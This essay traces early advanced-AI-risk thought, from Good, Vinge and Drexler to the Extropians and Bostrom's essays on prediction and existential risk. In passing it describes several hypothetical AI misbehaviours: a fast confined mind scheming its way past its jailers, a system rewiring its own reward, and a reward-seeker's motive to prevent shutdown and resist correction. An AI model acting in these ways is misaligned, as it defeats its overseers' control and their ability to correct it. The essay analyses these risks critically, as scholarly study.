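# How early research on advanced AI risk drew in scholars from outside computer science

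## Advanced AI risk in the 1990s: the ideas and the people

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI ask what could go wrong if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, or superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. The gravest possibilities are existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Universities and AI companies now employ people to study these questions. In the 1990s, a small number of people, most of them outside academic AI, debated them largely by email.

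Early researchers on advanced AI risk thought computer scientists could answer only some of the questions it raised. Computer scientists could study whether a program can improve its own design. Predicting how rival governments would behave while one of them was close to having such a program required knowledge of war and diplomacy, and judging how much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe with survivors required ethics.

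### Good's intelligence explosion

They began from a thirty-year-old argument by I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician and statistician whom Alan Turing had recruited during the Second World War. In 1965 Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass anyone, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

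Good's argument depends mostly on the word "explosion". If a machine can out-design its makers, a better machine will follow, but this doesn't establish how long the sequence would continue or how fast it would go. If each round of redesign brought half the gain of the previous round, the total gain (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on) would never exceed twice the first, and progress would die out. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he didn't explain how the returns to design effort change as machines improve. People were still arguing about that in 1998.

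In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) observed that a human baby's ancestors had evolved for billions of years but had been human for only about a million. He reasoned that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would then be much more expensive, and a baby Newton only slightly more expensive than that. Engineers would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because very large brains become impossible to organise, but he thought a ceiling was unlikely.

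The same short chapter already covers topics well outside computing. Good expected the machines to cause unemployment and overpopulation, and to have to suggest economic and political remedies for these problems. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits Good's 1965 paper with the first clear statement of the idea. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, dates it earlier. In 1959 Good wrote that the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was asking for an association to consider the matter.

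### Vinge's symposium paper

Good remarked in 1965 that hardly anyone raised the point outside science fiction. Vernor Vinge, who did most to revive it, was a science fiction novelist with a doctorate in mathematics who taught in the Department of Mathematical Sciences at San Diego State University. In March 1993 he gave a paper at a symposium subtitled "Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering in the Era of Cyberspace", which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored.

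In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He thought this intelligence might come from an AI program, from a large computer network and its users "waking up", from interfaces so close that person and computer act as one mind, or from biological improvement of the human brain.

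Vinge expected problem-solving to speed up next. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running trials in their heads. He argued that minds able to run such trials faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals, and would work on creating even more intelligent minds, among other things. He called the event a singularity because existing models of human affairs would be useless beyond it. He listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results.

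Vinge then asked whether anyone could prevent this, and answered with amateur political science. Every advance in automation brings so large an economic and military advantage, he wrote, that a law against it only ensures that somebody else achieves it first. He turned to fiction for examples of such laws, citing Frank Herbert's *Dune*. The incentive he described is real, but he did not examine the long record on whether governments can agree to forgo a weapon that each of them wants.

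Vinge's case against confinement is better. He imagined a mind locked in a house, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the jailers, so even a slow, patient scheme to win freedom by giving them "helpful advice" would be over before they had discussed it. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and thought that minds different in kind would be even harder to predict. He also thought that building rules of conduct into the machine would not help, because rules strict enough for safety would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

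Vinge was candid about the weakest step in his argument, the hardware. At an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, most participants estimated that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this second group was right, the singularity might never come.

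### Why nanotechnology came into it

Anyone who had read about advanced AI risk by around 1990 had probably read about it in a book on another subject. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer and a founder of the Foresight Institute, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. The book was about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing that would use machines called assemblers, which would place atoms precisely and could copy themselves. It included a chapter on thinking machines because Drexler expected each technology to produce the other.

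Drexler expected AI to lead to assemblers by designing molecular machines. He pointed to EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that evolved its own rules of thumb. Lenat and the program had together won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, and Lenat credited about 40 percent of the results to EURISKO. Drexler expected its successors to bring the first assembler sooner and to have a stock of finished designs ready when it arrived.

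Drexler also argued that assemblers would lead to AI even if nobody ever worked out how thought works. Molecule-sized instruments would map a brain cell by cell, and engineers would build a device with the same pattern of connections out of faster parts. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so Drexler considered a millionfold speed-up conservative. At that speed, the machine would do about 2,800 hours of work in ten seconds, roughly a year's work for an engineer working eight hours a day. It would then design better assemblers, which would lead to better AI.

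Drexler made weaker claims about AI than his readers often remembered. He wrote that programming real intelligence would need new science and so lay "beyond firm projection". Copying the brain would avoid that problem, but it depended on assemblers, which nobody had built. AI and assemblers therefore did not give independent support to the forecast of very rapid change, but pairing them made their dangers look like one problem. Drexler thought that a ban on either technology would give the lead to whoever ignored it, and that AI raised questions ranging from molecular engineering and employment to "the philosophical basis of human rights". In October 1987 the home-computing magazine COMPUTE! (1987) was already discussing the two together, warning that the first replicators "could doom human muscle and mind to irrelevance". Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, would later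 address the military side of both.

### Academic AI and the Extropians

Drexler wrote at the peak of a boom in AI. Japan had announced a ten-year, $850 million programme of advanced computing in 1981. The US Department of Defense followed with a five-year, $600 million programme in 1983, and the Soviet Union with a smaller one in 1984. The boom ended within a few years. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, proved expensive to maintain and useless outside their narrow subjects. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed from 1987, the Pentagon cut its spending, and the Japanese programme ended in 1992 well short of its aims. Researchers call such a period an AI winter. Those who stayed in the field turned to neural networks, genetic algorithms and statistical methods, and to modest problems on which they could measure progress. After two decades of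 missed forecasts, young academics had little to gain from talking about machines cleverer than people.

A few senior figures did so anyway. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI, wrote the foreword to Drexler's book. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence but that humanity should build them anyway, because only a more capable culture could survive plagues and asteroids. But in Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs to 1993 and is not presented as complete, Moravec is the only professional AI or robotics researcher after Turing with his own entry. The other entries after Turing are for Good, Vinge, novelists and a couple of other writers.

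The discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. Extropians were an optimistic and mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Max More, who had trained as a philosopher, and a friend who went by Tom Morrow started the Extropy Institute in 1990. By then, according to *The Subculture*, an account of the movement, the movement had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. The record of the list's first years is thin, so it is often impossible to say who first had which idea. Muehlhauser thought all posts before 1998 were private until a reader pointed out that the public archive also holds posts from 1996 and 1997.

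Four of the list's subscribers matter most for what follows. Nick Bostrom had studied physics, philosophy and computational neuroscience and was writing a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics. Robin Hanson had done AI research at Lockheed and NASA before earning a doctorate in social science at Caltech, and in 1998 he was a health policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. Anders Sandberg was studying computational neuroscience in Stockholm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had attended neither high school nor university and held no post. By September 1999 he was asking the list how institutes of this kind find founders and money, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999).

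In a September 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, Hanson tried to make Vinge's claim about speed more precise by comparing it with measures economists use, such as growth in world output. Growth had risen enormously over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though the human brain had not become any faster. Computers had then become vastly faster without growth rising much. Processor speed alone therefore seemed a poor guide to progress.

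Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on encryption software, replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to show up in the figures, but that they would come to dominate it within decades. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and calculated that the economy would then double perhaps every two years. Bostrom puts the modern doubling time of world output at about fifteen years, so annual growth would rise from just under 5 percent to about 41 percent. Hanson doubted that even this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

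In his reply, which Hanson forwarded, Vinge retreated to claiming only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. He ranked a very abrupt takeoff as the most likely outcome and no singularity at all as the second most likely, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle". He complained, justly, that many people on the list expected huge and rapid change, but few agreed on what it was or why, and no single version was examined long enough for anyone to refute it.

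### Borrowing, recruiting and training

Outside disciplines can enter a subject like this in different ways, and people who call early AI risk research "interdisciplinary" tend to blur them.

The easiest way to draw on another discipline is to borrow its ideas. Good, a statistician, based his account of how a machine might think on a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which brain cells that fire together come to act as a unit. He could do this from published work, without a psychologist's help. The drawback is that nobody from the other discipline checks the result, so a forecast about arms races could be published with precedents taken from a novel.

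Recruiting specialists provides that check, but it requires an institution with something to offer them. When Hanson and Yudkowsky published their later arguments as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He also gave at least part of his time to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, as a research associate.

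Training generalists means teaching researchers the basics of many disciplines so they can work on problems that fall between them. Bostrom, with his background in physics, neuroscience and philosophy, is the obvious example, and he later recommended such researchers, calling them "polymaths". A generalist may notice that an argument about software depends on an assumption about economics, but may not know enough economics to judge that assumption.

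The distinction depends more on how a scholar became involved than on who the scholar was. Hanson knew growth theory as well in 1998 as he did later at Oxford's institute. But in 1998 no one had recruited him, and the Extropians could use an economist's methods only because someone who knew those methods happened to subscribe.

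## Philosophy: Bostrom's case for a generalist who predicts

While still a doctoral student, Nick Bostrom proposed a more deliberate route into this work than Hanson's arrival on the Extropians' list. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he called for "a philosophy whose aim is prediction" and for able people who would work on it full time. He revised the essay twice, the second time in September 1998, and gave it the subtitle "How philosophers could make themselves useful".

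### The argument for a generalist

Bostrom began by arguing that the need for a generalist was urgent. By his figures, scientific knowledge had doubled every 10 to 20 years since the Second World War, and processor speed had doubled about every 18 months. He expected the resulting technologies to raise factual questions on which the survival of intelligent life might depend. These questions spanned many sciences. Scientists tended to think them too difficult and left them to politicians and the press, who didn't know the science.

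Bostrom argued that consulting experts one at a time would not help much. Someone still has to judge how much each expert's contribution matters to the whole problem, which requires a sound grasp of the basic principles of every discipline involved. He concluded that a few first-rate polymaths should learn those principles and make the overview their job.

One of his illustrations was the "Great Filter", Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly every habitable planet from producing a species that colonises space. If life starts easily and often leads to technology, and if technological species can build self-copying probes and at least some send them out, people should have seen signs of this by now. They haven't, so at least one of these assumptions is probably false. To work out which, a person would have to know why oxygen took so long to build up on the early Earth, whether molecular nanotechnology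 is feasible, and what a superintelligence would advise its makers about expanding into space. If the filter is a disaster that strikes species soon after they reach our stage, identifying it would also mean predicting what is likely to happen to us.

Bostrom imagined a critic objecting that nobody can master all of today's science, and he agreed. He wanted as many specialists as before, and expected the polymath to learn only the principles of each field. That makes the job possible, but a polymath who traced the filter to some step in cell evolution would still have to rely on a biologist's estimate of how likely that step was. Bostrom accepted that the main question could be answered with no more certainty than its most uncertain part.

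The need for somebody to connect the disciplines also does not mean that one person must master them all. Even Bostrom's essay drew on other people's help. He thanked 23 people for discussions and comments, among them philosophers of science, the astronomer Ian Crawford, Drexler, Finney, Gubrud and Hanson. Near the end of the essay, he praised Hanson's proposal for markets in which people would bet on disputed scientific claims. The prices would give policy-makers a consensus estimate of each claim's probability, and no participant would need to understand every field. Bostrom did not consider whether such a market might replace part of the polymath's work. Somebody would still have to decide which claims were worth a bet and how the answers fitted together, and the case for a generalist is strongest for those tasks.

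Bostrom's historical reason for making the generalist a philosopher was that philosophers have been free to study whatever interested them, and that one science after another grew up under that freedom. The study of the future could do the same. This is a good reason to study the subject in a philosophy department, but it is irrelevant to whether philosophers would get the answers right.

He also thought that philosophers' training in analysis and in clarifying concepts was a uniquely good foundation for the scientific knowledge they would need to add, though he admitted that some of them had little feel for how science works in practice. His last reason was that some old philosophical problems have implications for what will happen. His leading example was the doomsday argument. A philosopher could work on such problems as a specialist while learning the rest as a generalist.

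### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s. Another astrophysicist, Richard Gott, published a version in *Nature* in 1993, and the philosopher John Leslie defended it at length in a 1996 book. The argument starts with two urns in front of you. One holds ten balls and the other holds a million, each set numbered from 1, but you don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7.

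Before the draw, each urn was equally likely to be the one with ten balls. The chance of drawing number 7 is 1 in 10 from the small set and 1 in 1,000,000 from the large one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the left urn holds ten balls:

(1/2 × 1/10) ÷ (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) = 100,000/100,001 ≈ 0.99999

Nobody disputes this calculation. Carter and Leslie then replace the urns with two possible human histories, and the numbered balls with people in order of birth. Bostrom estimated that somebody alive in the 1990s was about the 60 billionth person born. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion. If you treat your birth rank as a random draw, the chance of getting it is 1 in 100 billion in the short history and 1 in 100 trillion in the long one. Learning your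 rank therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the short history by 1,000. Somebody who thought early extinction had a 1 percent chance would have to raise that to about 91 percent.

Most people feel that this argument must be flawed, but Bostrom noticed that they disagree about where. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first, and a low rank is 1,000 times more likely in the short history than in the long one. This answers the common objection that a low rank shows nothing because any particular rank is improbable.

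Another complaint is that nobody learns their birth rank, because they always knew roughly when they were born. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, answered it with a thought experiment of Leslie's. In it, you are in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your rank. Learning that it was above 100 billion would rule out the short history. Learning that it was lower must therefore count at least slightly in favor of the short history, because your beliefs would be inconsistent if the evidence could only count against it. Bostrom thought the argument applied even without the forgetting, unless you had already taken your rank fully into account when you first estimated humanity's prospects, which almost nobody had done.

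### The step from urns to people

The weak point is the idea that being born is like being drawn from an urn. Bostrom tested it with a thought experiment. An experimenter puts one sleeping volunteer on each floor of three 100-floor buildings, and one on each of the first three floors of a fourth building. He then picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it.

You wake up in a windowless room. Of the 303 volunteers, 300 were in the full buildings, so Bostrom put the chance that you are in one of them at 99 percent. You then learn that you are on the second floor. Every building has exactly one volunteer on that floor, so the chance falls to 75 percent, the same as before the experimenter woke anybody. A doomsday reasoner who starts at 75 percent and treats the second floor as a random draw from the building's occupants ends up at 8 percent. The answers differ because being awake is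 itself evidence for a full building, and the doomsday reasoner leaves that evidence out.

If the same holds for human history, the argument fails. A history with 1,000 times as many people is 1,000 times as likely to include you and 1,000 times less likely to put you so near its beginning, so the two factors cancel. The argument leaves out what philosophers call the self-indication assumption, that your existence is a reason to believe that many observers exist.

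Leslie seems to have accepted the comparison, provided that the experimenter runs the experiment only once. He agreed that the odds would approach Bostrom's over many runs, but thought that a different principle applied to a single run. Bostrom explained this reasoning with a coin toss that creates ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. After a single toss, the people whom the other result would have created don't exist, and you could not have observed your own nonexistence. So on Leslie's view, being alive is no evidence of how the coin landed. In an August 1998 discussion on the Extropians list, Bostrom said that he had once thought the self-indication assumption refuted the doomsday argument, but had since found big problems with the assumption. One was that anyone who accepts it and thinks an infinite universe possible should be almost certain of living in one.

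Bostrom found a different weakness. The evidence for doom depends partly on how many intelligent beings exist elsewhere. If there are R of them and N humans, and R doesn't depend on what happens to us, the chance that a random observer has your particular place in human history is 1/(R + N). When R is very large, this chance hardly changes between a short human future and a long one, so the evidence for doom almost disappears.

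The doomsday argument also depends on who counts as one of "us", which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hanson objected on the list that the argument supported only a prediction of change, since our descendants might have become too different to count. In *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, Bostrom (1998) suspected that this reading was viable, but warned that it was little comfort to anyone who hoped to survive personally into such a future. He had already allowed in his essay that one might count superhumanly intelligent computers among humanity's successors, in which case a world where machines replaced people and flourished would not be doomsday.

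Nearly thirty years later the dispute is still open. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, an article in the journal *Synthese*, argues that only that assumption blocks the doomsday argument. Without it, if a machine will destroy the world when a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, and nothing else threatens a long and populous future, a doomsday reasoner should expect 47, which is very hard to believe. But the assumption has its own difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. It lets someone favour a theory of a crowded universe over a rival without any astronomical evidence. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, maintained that a person can consistently reject both the assumption and the doomsday argument.

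Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep the doomsday shift. In their calculation, you rule out any total smaller than your own rank and weight every larger total N by 1/N. They call this a mild penalty on very large totals, though it still gives 100 trillion 1,000 times less weight than 100 billion. They also report an objection from the statistician Radford Neal, who rejects the 1/N factor because the last survivor of a catastrophe could apply the same reasoning backwards and conclude that few people had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept that inference but answer that the survivor would have plenty of other evidence about the past to outweigh it.

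A more radical reply is that birth ranks were never drawn at all, because no physical process assigned them. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that without such a process, rationality permits people to have probabilities about things like their birth rank but doesn't require them to. On his website, Bostrom himself calls the doomsday argument "inconclusive", though not for any trivial reason.

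Bostrom was right that a problem in philosophy can bear on a forecast, but several decades of work on this one have not produced a number that anyone could safely use. Even if the argument is sound, it only multiplies a probability that must come from elsewhere. Bostrom said that people should base their starting estimates on direct evidence about wars, plagues and other dangers, which comes from historians, biologists and physicists. The argument also does not distinguish AI from the other ways the human population might end.

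### A discipline yet to be founded

Bostrom also proposed a "philosophy of superintelligence", a discipline he said nobody had founded. He offered a long list of questions for it, many of them about ability. How much better would a humanlike mind predict things if it ran a million times faster, or had a larger memory or more neurons? How easily could it rediscover the greatest human inventions, and how much data would it need? How much does each science depend on data, on theory and on sheer intellect?

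Other questions concerned motives and control. Can we know anything about what a superintelligence would want? Could programmers make it benevolent in advance, or would fixed rules clash with its flexible thinking? Could it manipulate people into serving its aims despite strict precautions? Could people use one superintelligence to control another?

He also asked whether such minds would agree with one another about philosophy, whether they would care for art or religion, and how anyone would count them if they could merge and divide quickly. He wondered how people would think of themselves once they were no longer the wisest beings. He suggested that people might keep up by becoming uploads, human minds copied from scanned brains and run on computers. He asked whether they would still feel human after the necessary changes, and whether it would matter if they didn't.

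Many of these are not philosophical questions in the usual sense. Historians of science and computer scientists could try to measure how much data it takes to rediscover an invention, and psychologists could help answer whether a machine could talk its way past its guards. The list is more useful as a set of problems for a new field than as evidence that the field belongs to philosophy.

Bostrom worked through one problem to show what a philosopher could contribute. He asked what would motivate a system that understood its own workings as well as a superb future neuroscientist might, and could rewire itself however it liked. He called such a system "autopotent", and thought superintelligences would tend to become autopotent, either because people gave them this power or because they were cunning enough to get it.

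Suppose an AI system's operators motivate it with pleasure and pain. They give it a hard physics problem and promise a reward for solving it. If the system's ultimate aim is to experience the reward, solving the problem is a slow way to get it. The system can switch on the pleasure directly, at the highest intensity and for as long as it likes. It can even put itself into exactly the state it would have been in after solving the problem. If it were sure that its operators wouldn't interfere, it would therefore have no interest in physics or anything else they wanted.

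Bostrom's remedy was to change the system's final goal. If that goal is for somebody to solve the physics problem, the system can predict that the problem would remain unsolved if it tampered with its own pleasure or made itself believe it had succeeded. It therefore has no reason to do either. He also suggested making the system value stability, so that it would regard changes to its own motivation as bad.

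This example shows the value of philosophical training better than the doomsday argument does. Wanting a reward is easy to confuse with wanting the thing that earns it, because the two usually go together in people and animals, and Bostrom needed no data to distinguish them. He also used the example to argue that a mind able to attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to something useful, such as gaining resources or protecting itself. People had often imagined that superintelligences would instead spend their time on intellectual or spiritual pursuits, for the enjoyment. Bostrom warned against assuming that the laws of human psychology would apply to machines.

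However, the remedy leaves the hardest part unsolved. A machine given the goal of solving a problem in the outside world has to represent that goal somehow, and to judge from its own sensors and memory whether it has reached it. Bostrom did not explain how to make the representation refer to the physics problem rather than to an internal record marked "solved". A system with a stable external goal is also safe only if the goal is a good one, since it would resist later corrections for the same reason that it resists tampering. His condition that the operators not interfere raises a similar worry about the pleasure-seeker, because a machine that seeks endless reward has a motive to stop anybody from switching it off. Bostrom fairly described his arguments here as "naive, oversimplified and very preliminary".

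### The charge of speculation

Bostrom expected readers to say that all this belonged in science fiction. He replied that "we can't know anything at all about these matters" is itself a philosophical claim that needs an argument. He saw no reason to treat the subject as less academic than aesthetics or political philosophy. Later in the essay, he argued that people will base very consequential decisions on guesses about the future whether or not they admit it, so they should discuss those guesses and use whatever science applies.

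The practical point is the stronger of the two. A government that ignores superintelligence because nobody can predict it is in effect betting that it won't arrive soon. But this doesn't show that an argued guess is better than an unargued one. A long chain of plausible steps can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Bostrom saw this danger in other people's work on extraterrestrial life, which he complained had stretched ordinary statistics to produce figures with "a false sense of achieved rigor". Anyone who remembered the 0.99999 from the urns but forgot the assumptions needed to apply it to people could be misled in the same way. Bostrom advised his fellow speculators to distinguish plainly for outsiders between fantasy, speculation, reasonable extrapolation and established science.

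### The forty-year forecast

Bostrom thought there was a better than even chance that somebody would create superintelligence within 40 years, and that it might happen much sooner. His prediction can be tested in 2037, counting from the essay's first version, or in 2038, counting from its last revision.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) estimated when computers would match the human brain's processing power. Bostrom multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and estimated that a computer would need at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had compared the human retina with computer vision programs and reached a figure a thousand times lower, 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach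 Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure by October 2005.

Bostrom's expectations about software have fared worse. He thought the most promising approach was to learn how the brain works and imitate its principles, and he made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by passing error signals backwards through them, would scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers have since used it to train the much larger networks behind today's language models, without first working out how the brain learns. If superintelligence does arrive when he predicted, it may well come from a method he thought unpromising.

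He also became more cautious about the date. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had meant to set out the case *for* superintelligence by 2033 and had never denied that there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by that year below 50 percent, which few readers of the earlier paper would have guessed. That estimate is compatible with better than even odds by 2037 or 2038.

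As of December 2026, no publicly known system meets Bostrom's definition, which required a machine to drastically outperform the best people in every way, including wisdom and social skills. But his forecast has more than a decade to run, and it no longer looks eccentric. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the philosopher's median date for transformative AI as 2038, almost exactly when Bostrom's 40 years run out. Ord's term covers AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science, so his forecast is not quite the same as Bostrom's. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years (Reed, 2026).

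Bostrom now treats the arrival date of superintelligence as something that governments and companies can choose. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) covers only the interests of people already alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligent medicine could raise this to 1,400. Launching at once would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everybody stayed below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on leaving out future generations, which he reserves for separate work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including the kind of reasoning behind the doomsday argument, which he still thinks are important but finds harder to analyze. In 1997 he had offered that kind of reasoning as a prime example of how philosophers could help.

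### Do philosophers predict well?

Bostrom's three reasons for choosing philosophers did not include a record of successful prediction. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right and can adjust, while a philosopher who writes about superintelligence may wait forty years to find out. Training in analysis helps with finding hidden assumptions, as it did with the system that rewards itself, but it gives no practice in estimating how soon an engineer will finish something.

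In the essay, for example, Bostrom reported a Japanese project's plan to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, and concluded that the pursuit of superintelligence was "closing in". Nobody had built such a brain by 2001. Bostrom had described the plan accurately and warned that very hard problems lay ahead, but someone who had spent years building neural networks would have been better able to estimate how far behind schedule the project was likely to fall.

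Bostrom's most ambitious link between philosophy and prediction concerned desire. In his view, as technology gives people more power over the world, the world will depend less on accident and more on what they want. Drugs and other techniques will also let people change their wants. Their higher-order desires, the philosophical term for what they want to want, would then determine their other wants and, through them, the world. He suggested that to foresee the distant future, a person might mainly need to know the limits set by physics and the higher-order desires of whoever holds the most power when these techniques arrive. This is an interesting idea that a philosopher is well placed to have, but using it requires knowing who will hold power, and philosophers have no special knowledge of that. Historians and political scientists at least study how people have won and kept power.

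Bostrom treated consciousness and personal identity in a similar way. Whether people accept uploading will depend partly on whether they believe the upload is still the same person. The forecast therefore depends on what people believe about an old philosophical puzzle, and a survey may reveal that better than an argument would. Bostrom linked people's beliefs to the puzzle's answer by supposing that if a puzzle has a correct answer that people can discover, informed opinion will tend to settle on it. However, philosophers have discussed personal identity for more than three centuries without reaching agreement.

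The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, notes that he rarely makes concrete predictions. It describes the contribution of his later book on superintelligence as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of existing ideas. That work is valuable, though more modest than what he proposed in 1997, and it is closer to what the essay does well. In the essay, he took questions that people on the Extropians list had argued about piecemeal, stated them separately and showed which depended on which.

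Bostrom was recruiting philosophers mostly for a job their discipline had not trained them to do, though he did not want them to replace specialists. They would have to study neuroscience, evolutionary biology or computing before they could be of much use, and only the work on problems like the doomsday argument would draw on what they already knew. Bostrom had taken that path himself. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, even his first degree, at Gothenburg, combined philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI. When he later hired researchers at Oxford, he looked for "some kind of polymathy", and most of the people his institute employed were not philosophers. In 1997, however, he had no posts to offer. He did not say who would pay a philosopher to spend years studying other fields, or who would check the results, and he ended by recommending the World Transhumanist Association,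 which he had helped to found.

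## Existential risk as a subject shared by several disciplines

Asking philosophers to become polymaths was a slow way to bring in other disciplines. In his next attempt, Bostrom defined a subject, existential risk, that astronomers, virologists, economists and ethicists could each recognise as partly theirs. They could contribute to it without leaving their own fields or holding any view about AI.

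Another philosopher, John Leslie of the University of Guelph in Ontario, had already covered the different parts of the subject in one book, *The End of the World* (Leslie, 1996). Leslie, who defended the doomsday argument, began with war, pollution and disease, then turned to less familiar dangers, such as high-energy physics experiments. He then asked how to judge the risks and why anyone should want human history to continue. His last chapter discussed the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory in which two parties who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

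Leslie, a philosopher, drew on the published work of physicists, doctors and game theorists, which left him open to criticism on the details. *The Long View*, a blog, objects that he assumed the human population grows geometrically, when most animal populations level off. Leslie also complained that politicians and philosophers were ignoring the dangers to future generations, though at least one other philosopher took them up. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays they edited, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) thanked Leslie for having stimulated their interest in extreme risk many years before.

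### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) grew out of a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims can recover. People can recover from a car theft, a national recession or the thinning of the ozone layer, which harms the whole world, but not from a fatal car crash or a genocide that destroys a people. Bostrom gave the name "existential risks" to those that are both global and terminal, where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

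Existential risk, defined as a threat to the survival or potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", covers more than human extinction, because people could lose their potential and stay alive. The definition is also narrower in one way, since human extinction might not count if people were replaced by machines that qualified as Earth-originating intelligent life.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, taking some of the names from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. He ranked the possible bangs by rough likelihood. The deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and then the possibility that our world is a computer simulation that somebody will switch off. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, ahead of engineered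 diseases and well ahead of asteroids.

In a *crunch*, people survive but never become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for a society whose members have gained far greater abilities and much longer lives through technology. Civilisation might collapse after using up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, leaving the survivors unable ever to rebuild it. In a *shriek*, some people or machines become posthuman but achieve only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. For instance, the first uploaded mind to make itself vastly more intelligent might stop others from doing the same and arrange the world to suit itself.

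A *whimper* is the slowest kind of existential catastrophe. Uploads and intelligent machines could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them would work much faster than natural selection does among people. Those that spent resources on play, or on anything else that didn't help them compete, would lose ground to the rest. The winners might not be conscious. Bostrom thought the only way to prevent this might be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

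Bostrom placed failures of superintelligence in more than one class of existential risk. His example of a bang was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. A shriek would result if a machine took over and carried out faulty goals without killing everybody, or if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and imposed its own narrow values. In a footnote on crunches, he also classed a machine that merely holds humanity back for ever as a shriek, unless the machine was too limited to count as posthuman itself.

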